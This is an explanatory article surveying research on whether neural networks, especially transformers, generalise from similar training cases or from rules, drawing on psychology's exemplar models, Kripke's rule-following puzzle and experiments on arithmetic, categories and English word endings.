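# Case-based and rule-based reasoning in neural networks, and whether training on many tasks favours rules

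## What is the difference between reasoning from cases and reasoning from rules?

Case-based and rule-based reasoning are two ways of answering a new problem. A neural network that reasons from cases relies on similar problems in its training data. One that reasons from rules applies a general procedure that works regardless of which examples it was trained on. Psychologists debated the same distinction in people long before language models existed. Both kinds of reasoning usually give the same answer to familiar problems, so the difference matters mainly when a problem is unlike anything in the training data.

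Two people can add 42 and 57 in different ways. One remembers that 42+56 is 98 and 43+57 is 100, and answers 99 because the sum should fall between them. This is interpolation, which means predicting a new case from its similarity to known ones. The other writes the numbers in columns, adds 2 and 7 to get 9, adds 4 and 5 to get 9, and reads off 99. Both give the same answer, so we can't tell from this sum which method each person used. But given 4,257+5,742, the first person couldn't answer without knowing sums close to that one, while the second could repeat the same steps for two more columns.

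A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers train it on a set of worked examples, the training set, using an algorithm that compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. They keep other examples back as a test set, to measure how well the network does on problems it was not trained on. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere, so that it does well on the training set but noticeably worse on the test set. Most of the recent debate concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and other large language models. These models take in text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and predict the next one. Developers first train them on an enormous body of text and can then fine-tune them, which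 means training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

### Taking the neighbouring examples away

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) turned the contrast between the two adders into definitions that can be tested on a transformer. The experimenter removes the training examples that resemble a test question and trains the network again. If the network answered the question correctly before but now gets it wrong, it was relying on those examples, and its reasoning was case-based. A network that has learned the underlying rule should do about as well without them, and its reasoning is rule-based.

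These definitions describe behaviour. Some programs keep a database of past cases and search it for the nearest match, but Hu and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean this. A trained transformer has only its weights, which hold no separate record of an example such as 42+56. The example could only have influenced the network by adjusting those weights during training. Asking whether the network "uses" a case therefore means asking what would have happened without it, and the direct way to find out is to train a second network without that case.

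The usual test set, picked at random, won't show whether a model reasons from cases or from rules. For example, if researchers pick test questions at random from all the sums of two numbers below 100, nearly every test sum has close neighbours left in the training set, so both kinds of reasoner score well. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to remove a whole neighbourhood from the training set, as Hu and colleagues did by cutting a square block out of the addition table.

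The training set must still contain whatever a learner would need to find the rule, which limits how much one can remove. Hu and colleagues note that it should at least contain every token that appears in the test, since a network that has never seen the digit 7 can fail on 42+57 for reasons unrelated to cases or rules.

### Unit rules

The part of that condition about the digit 7 is easy to meet. But column addition also takes some memory. To add 42 and 57 in columns, a model must already know that 2+7 is 9 and that 4+5 is 9. Hu and colleagues call such facts unit rules. If an experimenter deleted every training example with a 2 above a 7, even a model that adds in columns might fail on 42+57, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude from the removal test that it reasons from cases.

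Hu and colleagues distinguish rule-based from case-based reasoning by how many unit rules the network needs. Reasoning is rule-based if the set of unit rules is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it, and case-based if covering them all is hard or impossible. They need this criterion because, if rule-based reasoning rests on memorised facts, a network that has memorised "42+57=99" outright could also be described as following a rule, one that applies only to that sum. Hu and colleagues accept that the unit rules for such a network are the cases themselves.

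Someone who adds column by column needs only 200 facts, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 (10 × 10 × 2), and these suffice for numbers of any length. Someone who memorises whole sums needs 10,000 facts for numbers up to 99, ten billion for numbers up to 99,999, and an infinite list for all whole numbers.

On a bounded range, though, both lists are finite, so the distinction depends on what counts as a "reasonable size", which is a matter of degree. A network could memorise all the sums of two-digit blocks, with and without a carry, and chain the blocks together to add long numbers. It would need 20,000 facts instead of 200. It would still generalise to any length, and a large training set could cover its facts, so by the definition it follows a rule, though one that requires more memorisation. Hu and colleagues seem to accept this, saying that the more basic the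 unit rules are, the less memorisation the process needs and the more clearly it counts as reasoning by rule.

### Exemplars, rules and the continuum between them

The psychological version of the distinction grew up around categories: how does someone decide that an unfamiliar animal is a bird? On the exemplar view, people store the individual examples they have met (the exemplars) and compare the newcomer with them. The best-known formula for this appears in Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, which builds on a 1978 model by Medin and Schaffer. The probability that a person puts item *i* into category *J* is

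$$P(J \mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in J} N_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{K}\sum_{k\in K} N_k\, s_{ik}}, \qquad s_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}}$$

*s* is the similarity between two items, and *N* is the relative frequency of an example during learning. The numerator adds up the new item's similarity to every stored example of category *J*, and the denominator does the same for the stored examples of all categories. Similarity falls off exponentially with *d*, the distance between two items when their features are used as coordinates, so near neighbours contribute far more to the sum than distant ones.

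This formula contains no rule, but its predictions can match the behaviour of people who seem to be using one. Nosofsky applied it to an experiment that Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth published in 1977, in which people learned to sort descriptions of individuals into two clubs. Each description gave an age, an education and a marital status, which the experimenters coded with the numbers 1 to 4. Under the membership rule, more 1s than 2s meant Club 1, more 2s than 1s meant Club 2, and any 4 meant neither. After training, people were most confident about which clubs the two pure types, 111 and 222, belonged to, though they had never seen either in training. Other psychologists took this as evidence that people had learned something more abstract than the individual cases.

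Nosofsky got the same pattern using only stored cases and one adjustable number. At that number's best setting, an example that differs from the new item in one feature has a similarity of about 0.12, and one that differs in two has a similarity of about 0.014. The formula then puts 111 into Club 1 with probability 0.865, compared with 0.78 for 112, which people had seen often. The probability for 111 is higher because 111 differs in only one feature from 112, 121 and 211, all frequent members of Club 1, and in more features from the frequent members of Club 2. Across all items, the model's ordering had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ordering of people's confidence.

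The data are averages over people, as Nosofsky warns, and some individuals may well have worked out the rule. Still, good performance alone does not show that people used a rule. The categories followed one, and people correctly classified items they had never seen, but a model without a rule reproduced their responses.

In rule models of categories, by contrast, a person decides which few features settle the matter and ignores the rest. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) applied this contrast to machine learning in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They call a decision rule-based if it uses the minimal set of features that supports the boundary between two categories, and exemplar-based if it uses many or all of the features. They follow the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos, who argued in 2005 that rules and similarity are the two ends of one continuum,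 set by how many of an object's properties go into the decision. Judging that something is red takes one property, judging that it is a telephone takes many, and plenty of other judgements fall in between.

Pothos's proposal drew immediate objections. Bailey (2005), in *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations*, argued that rule use and similarity differ in kind, because using a rule means applying abstract knowledge to the item itself, whereas similarity is a relation between that item and another. Dominey (2005), in *The discontinuity between rules and similarity*, objected that anyone who believes in a continuum should produce a single mechanism, such as a neural network, that covers all of it, and that Pothos had declined to try.

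That dispute is about what happens in the mind, and the removal test doesn't require settling it. But counting features and removing examples can lead to different classifications of the same model. Suppose an image classifier labels any animal on grass a cow. It uses one feature, which puts it at the rule end of Pothos's scale. That feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The classifier's success depends entirely on which pictures the training set contained, so it does not reason from rules in Hu and colleagues' sense.

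Whether rules or cases work better depends on the data. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an exemplar-based learner does poorly on new combinations of familiar features, while a rule-based learner over-generalises when the data contain many rare exceptions. English verbs have many exceptions, and a child who says "goed" instead of "went" is applying the regular past-tense rule to one of them.

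### Why examples never settle which rule

There is a deeper difficulty about rules, which the philosopher Saul Kripke set out in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that every number you have ever added was smaller than 57, and someone now asks you for 68+57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that you ought to answer 5, because what you have always meant by "plus" is another function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

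$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Under quus, 42+57 is also 5. Kripke agreed it was wild to suggest that you meant quus all along, but he asked what fact about you makes the suggestion false.

The obvious answers to the sceptic are weaker than they look. If you say that you learned a general instruction for adding, not just a list of sums, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that instruction in the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. If you say that you were disposed to answer 125 had anyone asked, the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only at numbers too large for you to have any disposition to add them. Kripke also considered and rejected the argument that addition is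 the simpler hypothesis. Pointing out that people make mistakes doesn't help either, because the sceptic grants you a perfect memory and flawless arithmetic, and is asking which function your arithmetic was supposed to compute.

Philosophers still disagree about how to answer him. For a network, the puzzle is milder but harder to escape. A trained network does compute a definite function, since its weights determine its output for every possible input. But the training examples did not single out that function, because infinitely many others fit them equally well. Dasgupta and colleagues write that extrapolation is "always underdetermined by data". A network's inductive bias, which comes from its architecture and training, makes it favour one of these functions over the others.

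Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this argument to testing language models. The training data correspond to your past sums, so a high score on held-out questions does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. Neither does a high score on a finite batch of unusual questions, since a quus-like function may give the same answers as the rule on those too and different answers elsewhere. Barman et al. consider Kripke's own solution, in which a community holds its members to the shared rule by continually correcting them. A model under test gets no such correction, only a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases.

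In its strongest form, this argument implies that no finite test could show that a network, or even a schoolchild, follows a rule. Barman and colleagues nevertheless propose finite tests of their own. Quus is more useful as a guide to what a given test can rule out. Asking for 68+57 rules out a function that departs from addition at 57, but not one that departs from it at 1,000. Similarly, if a network fails after an experimenter removes the neighbouring examples, even though every unit rule could still be learned, that is fairly direct evidence that it depended on those examples. If it succeeds, the experimenter has ruled out only dependence on those particular examples. Hu and colleagues accordingly say that a network that does well however they divide the data is "likely" reasoning by rule.

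How a network fails also helps show whether it has the rule. People who know how to add still sometimes forget to carry a digit, and do so more often in long sums. Barman and colleagues argue that a network that had the rule should also get worse gradually as problems grow, through slips of memory or precision. A sudden collapse just past the range of the training data looks much more like quus.

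### The claim about many tasks

If the examples don't determine which rule a network should learn, a different set of examples might help it learn the right one. Multi-task training means training one network on examples from many different tasks, together or in stages. One hope is that this makes the network rely less on surface text, which is the wording, format and names used to present a task, as opposed to the problem to be solved. "42+57=" and "Ann has 42 marbles and Bob gives her 57 more; how many has she now?" differ in surface text but require the same sum. A network that has seen only one task, always in the same phrasing, can tie its answers to that phrasing without doing any worse in training. This should work less well when the training examples cover dozens of tasks in dozens of phrasings.

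Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model on several tasks encourages it to move from case-based reasoning to a more robust, rule-based kind, because such training "reduces the risk of overfitting to a single task's text". Their preprint, *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, which shares some authors with the 2024 paper, describes a method called Meta-RFFT. The method writes a task's rules into the model's input, mostly as a Python program, and trains the model to recite and apply them step by step, first on 76 tasks and then on a new one. The researchers expected the model to learn what the tasks have in common, such as loops. They give the claim about rule-based reasoning as a reason to expect the method to work, but cite no source or experiment for it there.

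A network can stop overfitting to the text of one task and still depend on cases as much as before. For example, it might learn that the marble story and "42+57=" are the same question and still answer it by relying on 42+56 and 43+57.

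## How can a network's behaviour show which of the two it uses?

Instead of the removal test, researchers can choose training examples so that a learner that uses a rule and one that compares each new item with stored examples would answer the same question differently. Psychologists have long tested people this way, since they can't retrain a person from scratch. Dasgupta and colleagues turned the method into a protocol for neural networks.

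### Daxes and feps

Their illustration uses coloured shapes with two nonsense labels, "dax" and "fep", which nobody has prior beliefs about. Colour alone decides the label. Green things are daxes and purple things are feps. The test item is always a green circle, so the correct answer is always "dax". Only the labelled examples the learner gets beforehand vary.

| Condition | Labelled examples | Rule user's answer | Exemplar user's answer |
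|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either | either |
| Zero-shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | undecided |

Under cue conflict, colour and shape predict the label equally well in the examples. A learner that goes by colour will answer "dax", and one that goes by shape will answer "fep". This condition measures which feature the learner picks up more readily, which Dasgupta and colleagues call its feature-level bias. People usually go by shape, so most would probably say "fep". But a rule user and an exemplar user might each favour either feature, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart.

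In the zero-shot condition, every training example is a diamond, so the circle is new. A rule user and an exemplar user both answer "dax" for the green circle, the first because it applies the colour rule and the second because the circle shares its colour with the dax and has nothing in common with the fep.

Partial exposure adds one purple circle, labelled "fep", to the zero-shot examples. This changes nothing for a rule user, because colour still sorts every example correctly. Shape does not, because diamonds have carried both labels. For an exemplar user, the green circle now matches a dax in colour and a fep in shape, so similarity supports both labels.

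The measure is the accuracy lost when the purple circle comes in:

$$\text{EvR} = A_{\text{zero-shot}} - A_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

*A* is accuracy on the combination missing from training, and EvR stands for exemplar-versus-rule propensity. A network that uses the rule scores 0, and a higher score means more reliance on exemplars. The subtraction matters because a network could also fail under partial exposure if it never learned the colours or does badly on any new shape. Such a network would fail in the zero-shot condition too, so its EvR would stay low.

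To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two pictures have a similarity of 0.1 if they differ in one feature and 0.01 if they differ in both. In the zero-shot condition, the exemplar formula that Nosofsky used gives "dax" a probability of 0.1/(0.1+0.01), or 0.91. Under partial exposure this falls to 0.1/(0.1+0.1+0.01), or 0.48, so EvR is 0.43. In their experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues kept the two labels equally common by showing the green diamond twice as often as either fep. The second probability then becomes 0.2/(0.2+0.1+0.01), or 0.65, and EvR is 0.26. The sign of an exemplar user is therefore that it does worse after seeing an example that should have made no difference, even if it still does better than guessing.

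### Points, film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the measure on points in a plane, where one coordinate decided the label and the other was a distraction. Neither coordinate is easier to learn than the other, so feature-level bias can't interfere. A linear model, which can only separate the classes with a straight line, had an EvR of zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts a point's label from its similarity to the training points, had a high EvR. A neural network with two hidden units scored in between, and wider networks scored higher. Giving the linear model the product of the two coordinates as an extra input made it rely more on exemplars, and adding a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero brought its EvR back to zero.

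A test on text used a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The distraction was the word "film", which occurs in about half the reviews and is no more common in positive ones than in negative ones. When no training review contained "film", the network correctly classified 84% of new reviews that did. Under partial exposure, the training set also included reviews with "film", all of one sentiment. Accuracy on "film" reviews of the opposite sentiment was 30.1%, for an EvR of 0.54.

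An accuracy of 30.1% is well below the 50% expected by chance, so the network was often classifying by the word itself. The cue-conflict result of 19.7% shows that the network learned the word much more readily than the sentiment, and some of the drop must come from this feature-level bias. Dasgupta and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using celebrity photographs and six pairs of attributes, such as hair colour and sex. EvR was higher where the distracting attribute was easier to learn, but the fitted line still gave a positive EvR for pairs with no feature-level bias. The size of the image network made no difference.

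The photographs also provided a practical test, because blond men are rare in the collection. A network learning to recognise men classified blond men correctly 75% of the time if its training set had no blond people in it, and 60% of the time if it had blond women. For a network learning to recognise blond hair, the figures were 68% without non-blond men and 50% with them. In both cases, adding correctly labelled photographs made the network worse at classifying blond men, who were missing from the training set. This counts against any simple argument that more varied data favour rules, although the added variety was lopsided and created a misleading association between sex and hair colour.

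The networks may, then, just have been sensitive to that association. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that a different mixture of photographs with the same correlation between the attributes produced no such drop. But to keep the correlation fixed, the new mixture had to include some photographs of the combination used in the test, and training on those should improve a network's performance on that combination anyway.

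### Information in the weights and in the prompt

A transformer can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test on information in the prompt and on information in the weights, and got opposite results.

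Researchers trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on artificial items, each a list of 64 numbers, with each half serving as one feature. To test what the transformers learned in their weights, they kept each item's label fixed throughout training and left out one combination of features. The transformers labelled the missing combination entirely by rule, with no variation across ten training runs.

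To test how transformers generalise from the prompt, the researchers first trained them to use it. Each training sequence held twelve labelled items from three classes, with the labels reassigned at random every time, followed by an item from one of those classes. Either strategy solves such sequences, so this training shouldn't favour rules or exemplars. The researchers then tested the transformers on a combination of features missing from the labelled items. The transformers chose the labels of the two half-matching items equally often, as an exemplar user would. The prompt also included a third label as a check, because a transformer that was guessing would have chosen it as well.

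Language models behaved differently. Chan and colleagues gave a model with 70 billion weights a prompt in which red triangles and red squares were "hib" and blue squares were "fep", and asked about a blue triangle. The colour rule gives "fep". In a control prompt without the red squares, colour and shape were equally good guides. The model tended to go by colour even in the control, but it did so more often when the red squares were included. When the researchers relabelled the red squares so that shape was the better guide, the model went by shape more often than in the control. These shifts were smaller in a model with 7 billion weights and smaller still in one with 1 billion, which behaved almost exactly like an exemplar user.

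Chan and colleagues suggest that models learn to use rules in context from language, because it constantly recombines familiar parts, and that only large models do so. They showed that training can produce this behaviour in a small transformer, which became fully rule-based in context after training on sequences whose answers required the rule. But those sequences had the same form as the test, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary text has the same effect. The evidence on model size is also limited, because it comes from only three sizes.

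Networks that learn through their weights do not always use rules, either. The recurrent and image networks of Dasgupta and colleagues learned this way and leaned on exemplars. Chan and colleagues did not test learning through weights in their language models, because that would have required controlling the training text and expensive retraining. Later work on pretrained models suggests, if anything, that learning from the prompt favours rules more. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting using the same information. Fine-tuned models could fail at simple reversals of what they had learned, and in some cases models generalised better when the information was in the prompt. However, reversing a relation is a different skill from ignoring an irrelevant feature. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large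 Language Models* (2026) used invented formal languages and found that fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the language taught, while the results of prompting varied considerably between models.

### Copying or combining

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the closest recent counterpart to the partial-exposure test in the prompt. Each prompt sets up a tiny language in which word endings mark properties such as size and number. For example, *-or* might mean "big", *-um* "one" and *-nak* "many". The prompt shows three of the four combinations on made-up words and asks for the fourth, "big many", on a new word, *wug*. Combining the endings gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the closest example, a "big one", gives *wug-or-um*. A network that uses rules gets more help here than in the dax test, because the prompt also shows what each ending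 means by itself.

Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three fell between. Size alone doesn't explain the split. Comparing only those two answers, Yang and colleagues found that Pythia-12B, with 12 billion weights, gave the copied one 80% of the probability, while Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9%. The share fell steadily with size within the Qwen3 family, from 50% at 0.6 billion weights to almost zero at 8 billion, but showed no such trend within Pythia. Chan and colleagues' finding that bigger models are more rule-based in context therefore seems to hold within some families and not others, which makes training a likelier explanation than size alone.

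Which of the two a network uses can also change during training. Yang and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training and blocked its access to different parts of the prompt to see which parts affected its answer. Early on, the closest example influenced the answer more than the requested value did. This reversed somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training text, but the model did not beat chance at picking the right form from four options until about 1.5 trillion. The change is not always steady. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes tests in which the answers to the examples in the prompt follow a pattern, either all the same or running 1, 2, 3, but the correct answer to the final question breaks it. OLMo3-7B scored near 0% on a letter-counting version throughout its training. The larger OLMo3-32B did the actual task more often,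 but could suddenly go back to continuing the pattern.

A different test, the number game, can be given to both people and models. A player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges which others belong with them. The player may use a rule ("even numbers") or closeness ("numbers around 4"). Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, fitted a statistical model in which one parameter represents the preference for rules. The best-fitting value was 0.9 for people and 1, the maximum, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

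The fitted model matched o1-mini's answers poorly, so this result is weak evidence that o1-mini reasons by rule more than people do. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst, the fitted model's distance was 0.30 from people's answers and 0.49 from o1-mini's. Given a single number, o1-mini mostly accepted that number and nothing else, which is neither a rule nor a judgement of closeness. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B gave even less systematic answers.

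### Invented adjectives

All these tests use artificial categories. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues looked for the same distinction in ordinary English, which turns adjectives into nouns by adding *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives ending in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* (available, availability) and those ending in *-ish* take *-ness* (selfish, selfishness), but those ending in *-ive* or *-ous* can take either.

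*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) studied GPT-J, a language model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile.

That made it possible to give two much simpler models the same evidence. One, the Minimal Generalization Learner, works out rules from pairs of adjectives and nouns, such as "after *-tive*, add *-ity*", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other, the Generalized Context Model, stores all the pairs and picks the ending whose stored adjectives are most similar overall to the new one. Hofmann and colleagues fitted both to the pairs in the Pile, once counting each word a single time and once weighting words by how often they occur. Then they invented 50 adjectives for each class, checked that none appeared in the Pile, and compared the simple models' choices of ending with GPT-J's. The figures are the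 share of choices on which each model agreed with GPT-J:

| Adjective class | Invented example | Rules, each word once | Rules, by frequency | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

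The rule model and the analogy model make identical predictions for the regular classes, so GPT-J's regular behaviour there is not evidence for either. For the irregular classes, the frequency-weighted analogy model fits best. For example, the rule model predicts *-ity* for the invented word *pepulative* because of its *-tive* ending, whereas the frequency-weighted analogy model and GPT-J both pick *-ness*. The analogy model does so because *manipulative* is a close neighbour, and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile against 26 for "manipulativity".

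The margins are modest, though. Agreement of about 70% leaves much unexplained when there are only two endings to choose from, and for *-ive* the lead over the frequency-weighted rule model was not statistically significant.

GPT-J might still use rules for the regular classes and analogy for the rest. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on real nouns by measuring how strongly GPT-J favoured the form found in the Pile over the form that wasn't. They argue that if a rule produced all the *-ish* nouns, how common each noun is shouldn't affect this preference. It had an effect in every class, so they conclude that GPT-J handles none of them by rule. The result shows that GPT-J has stored information about individual words, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion, because a network could remember common nouns and also have a rule for new ones.

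People also seem to generalise by analogy here, but by counting each word once, however often it occurs. On the invented *-ive* adjectives, the analogy model that counted this way matched the majority choice of 22 English speakers 76% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-J and 44% for the newer GPT-4. In an experiment on sentence structure in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), by contrast, people generalised from grammatical form alone, using the relation between active and passive sentences. The language models made these generalisations only where they could also have used an analogy in meaning. Relying on analogy isn't necessarily a defect in a language model, and *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that tests of rule use have received too much weight, since people often depart from the rules of their own language.

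### What behaviour leaves open

A network can have a low EvR without using a rule. Suppose that, after training, a network's internal features encode colour but not shape. A green circle and a green diamond then have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of, say, 0.1 to anything purple. If the two labels are equally common, the exemplar formula gives "dax" a probability of 1/(1+0.1), or about 0.91, in both the zero-shot and the partial-exposure condition. The EvR is therefore exactly zero, even though the formula only adds up similarities to stored examples. In a similar result from Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian processes, which are exemplar models by construction, had a low EvR when the researchers set them to treat even distant points as similar.

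Whether that network uses a rule depends partly on the definition. Removing any one green diamond from a large training set wouldn't change its answer, so it could count as rule-based by Hu and colleagues' removal test.

A high EvR is also ambiguous. "Green diamonds are daxes and everything else is a fep" is a rule that fits every example in the partial-exposure condition. A network that had learned it would label the green circle a fep, and the protocol would classify this as exemplar-based because the rule uses two features where one would be enough. Strictly, EvR measures a preference for using many features over few.

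Results can also depend on when the experimenter stops training. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar and withheld some of the strings it allows. They could calculate the highest probability that knowledge of the grammar alone would justify for any string, so anything above that had to come from remembering the string. Early in training, the probabilities the networks assigned to familiar and withheld strings rose together towards this limit. In the larger networks, the probabilities of familiar strings later exceeded the limit, while those of withheld strings fell. Someone who tested the same network early and late would therefore reach opposite conclusions. These networks had none of the usual safeguards against overfitting and trained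 for up to a million steps, so the late stage may be less pronounced in other networks.

Finally, the experimenter has to choose the features. In a photograph, hair colour may correlate with lighting, age or make-up, and a network may use any of these even if no one has labelled them. EvR varied widely across the six pairs of attributes that Dasgupta and colleagues tried, so the score for one pair is a poor guide to the score for another. Hu and colleagues used arithmetic for their removal test, and arithmetic largely avoids this problem because the correct procedure is known.

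## Do transformers do arithmetic from cases?

Hu and colleagues concluded that transformers do arithmetic from cases. When they removed a block of neighbouring sums from the training data, their models failed on the sums in the middle of the block. Models of the same kind made no mistakes when far more sums were removed at random. This is good evidence about models that answer straight away, but weaker evidence about models that write out their working, because the block also contained facts needed for column addition.

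### A hole in the addition table

Hu and colleagues used five tasks, each with two numbers as input and a simple rule for the answer:

| Task | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | a + b, for numbers up to 99 | 42 and 57 give 99 |
| Modular addition | the remainder of a + b after division by 113 | 100 and 20 give 7 |
| Base-9 addition | a + b, with all numbers written in base 9 | 17 and 25 give 43 |
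| Linear regression | a + 2b + 3 | 10 and 20 give 53 |
| Chickens and rabbits | work out the animals from the number of legs and heads | 28 legs and 10 heads give 4 rabbits and 6 chickens |

The main experiments used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, and GPT-2-medium, which has 355 million. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy for each task, going through the training set 100 times. For plain addition, the block they removed contained every pair with both numbers from 40 to 60, or 441 of the 10,000 pairs.

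Hu and colleagues first checked that the models could learn the tasks. Models trained on a random 70% of the pairs got all the others right. Models trained with the block removed did worse, even though they had more than 95% of the pairs to learn from. They could still do the sums near the edges of the block but not those towards the middle. On a grid with one number along each axis, the failures form a patch that the researchers call a hole.

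The hole appeared wherever the researchers removed a block, and also when they removed three at once. Removing a block makes some digits rarer in the training set, so they repeated the rarer numbers until the digits were balanced, but the hole remained. It also remained when they extended the number range from 100 to 500 and enlarged the block in proportion. A GPT-2 trained from random weights had a hole in base-9 addition too.

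The size of the block did matter. With a side of 10 instead of 20, GPT-2 got every sum right, but in larger blocks its accuracy fell as the size increased. Hu and colleagues think this is because every sum in the small block is close to a training example, while those in the middle of a large block are not. GPT-2-medium generally did better than GPT-2 on the larger blocks, but worse on the smallest.

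### Scratchpads turn the hole into triangles

A scratchpad is a set of intermediate steps that a model learns to write before its answer. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add one column at a time, starting from the right, and to write each step as the sum of the two digits and the carry. This ought to help a model that depends on nearby sums, since each step involves only single digits.

It did help on blocks with a side of 20 or more, and accuracy no longer fell sharply as the block grew. The failures also moved. With a side of 20, they now filled two triangles, whose long edges ran along the boundary where a column begins to carry. Three sums from inside the block show the pattern:

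| Sum | Ones column | Tens column | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42+43 | 2+3+0: write 5 | 4+4+0: write 8 | right |
| 47+48 | 7+8+0: write 5, carry 1 | 4+4+1: write 9 | wrong |
| 57+58 | 7+8+0: write 5, carry 1 | 5+5+1: write 1, carry 1 | wrong |

GPT-2 can learn the step 4+4+0, where the last number is the carry, from the ones column of many training sums, such as 14+24. But no training sum contains the steps 4+4+1 or 5+5+1. Hu and colleagues found that the models succeeded when every step had appeared in training and failed otherwise. They took this as further evidence of case-based reasoning and wrote that the models "mechanically recite the seen unit rules" without generalising them. As a remedy, they proposed rule-following fine-tuning (RFFT), the single-task predecessor of Meta-RFFT.

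### Missing facts

That inference is questionable, because Hu and colleagues require the training set to supply whatever a learner needs to find the rule, and here it arguably didn't. Nothing is carried into the ones column, so in two-digit sums the step 4+4+1 can occur only in the tens column, when both numbers are in the forties. Every such pair was inside the block. The same is true of 4+5+1, 5+4+1 and 5+5+1. A pupil who had memorised the other 196 of the 200 column facts and knew how to chain them together would get 42+43 right and the other two sums wrong, just as GPT-2 did.

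Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, built a simple program that collects the column facts in its training sums and adds with them. It scored 100% on a random split, but 0% on a split that withheld certain combinations of tens digits and carry. The program doesn't reason from similar sums, yet it fails when training omits column facts it needs.

Hu and colleagues could reply that 4+4+1 isn't really a basic fact, because anyone who knows that 4+4 is 8 and that a carry adds one can work it out. The training set still held 96 of the 100 possible steps with a carry, and GPT-2 evidently did not learn from them what a carry does. This is a fair criticism of GPT-2, but it doesn't make the model's reasoning case-based, because adding from a table of 200 column facts counts as rule-based under Hu and colleagues' own definition.

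The larger triangle fits the missing-facts explanation less well. If its long edge is the line where sums reach 100, as the description suggests, it includes 52+53. That sum needs only 2+3+0 and 5+5+0, which both occur in the ones column of training sums. Hu and colleagues explain the failure by the fact that no training sum adds 5 and 5 in the tens column. If that is right, GPT-2 reused what it knew about 4+4 in a new column, but not what it knew about 5+5. A further test would be to put a single sum such as 47+48 back into the training set. If GPT-2 then got all the other sums that need 4+4+1 right, it was only missing that fact.

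Could missing facts also explain the original hole, in the models that answered directly? It is possible to calculate how someone adding in columns would do if they lacked only the facts that each block removes (taking all the blocks as centred on 50+50):

| Side of block | Pairs removed | Column facts lost | Share of the block a column adder could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121 | 0 | 100% |
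| 20 | 441 | 4 | 59% |
| 30 | 961 | 4 | 81% |
| 40 | 1,681 | 16 | 57% |

The block of side 10 removes no facts, so we'd expect a perfect score there, like GPT-2's, from either a column adder or a model that relies on close neighbours. The larger blocks distinguish the two. A column adder would do better at side 30 than at side 20, but GPT-2's accuracy kept dropping. GPT-2 also failed in different places from a column adder. Without the fact 4+4+1, a column adder would miss 41+49, which is close to the edge of the block, and get 51+52 right, which is close to the middle. GPT-2 tended to do the opposite. So it does seem to have depended on nearby sums when it answered directly.

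Training on every fact doesn't guarantee success either. Shintani trained a tiny single-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, which contain all 200 column facts. It got 92% of these sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056, the model got fewer than one in a thousand right. Another version, also trained on the longer layout, got 44% of the padded sums right but still failed on genuine three-digit sums.

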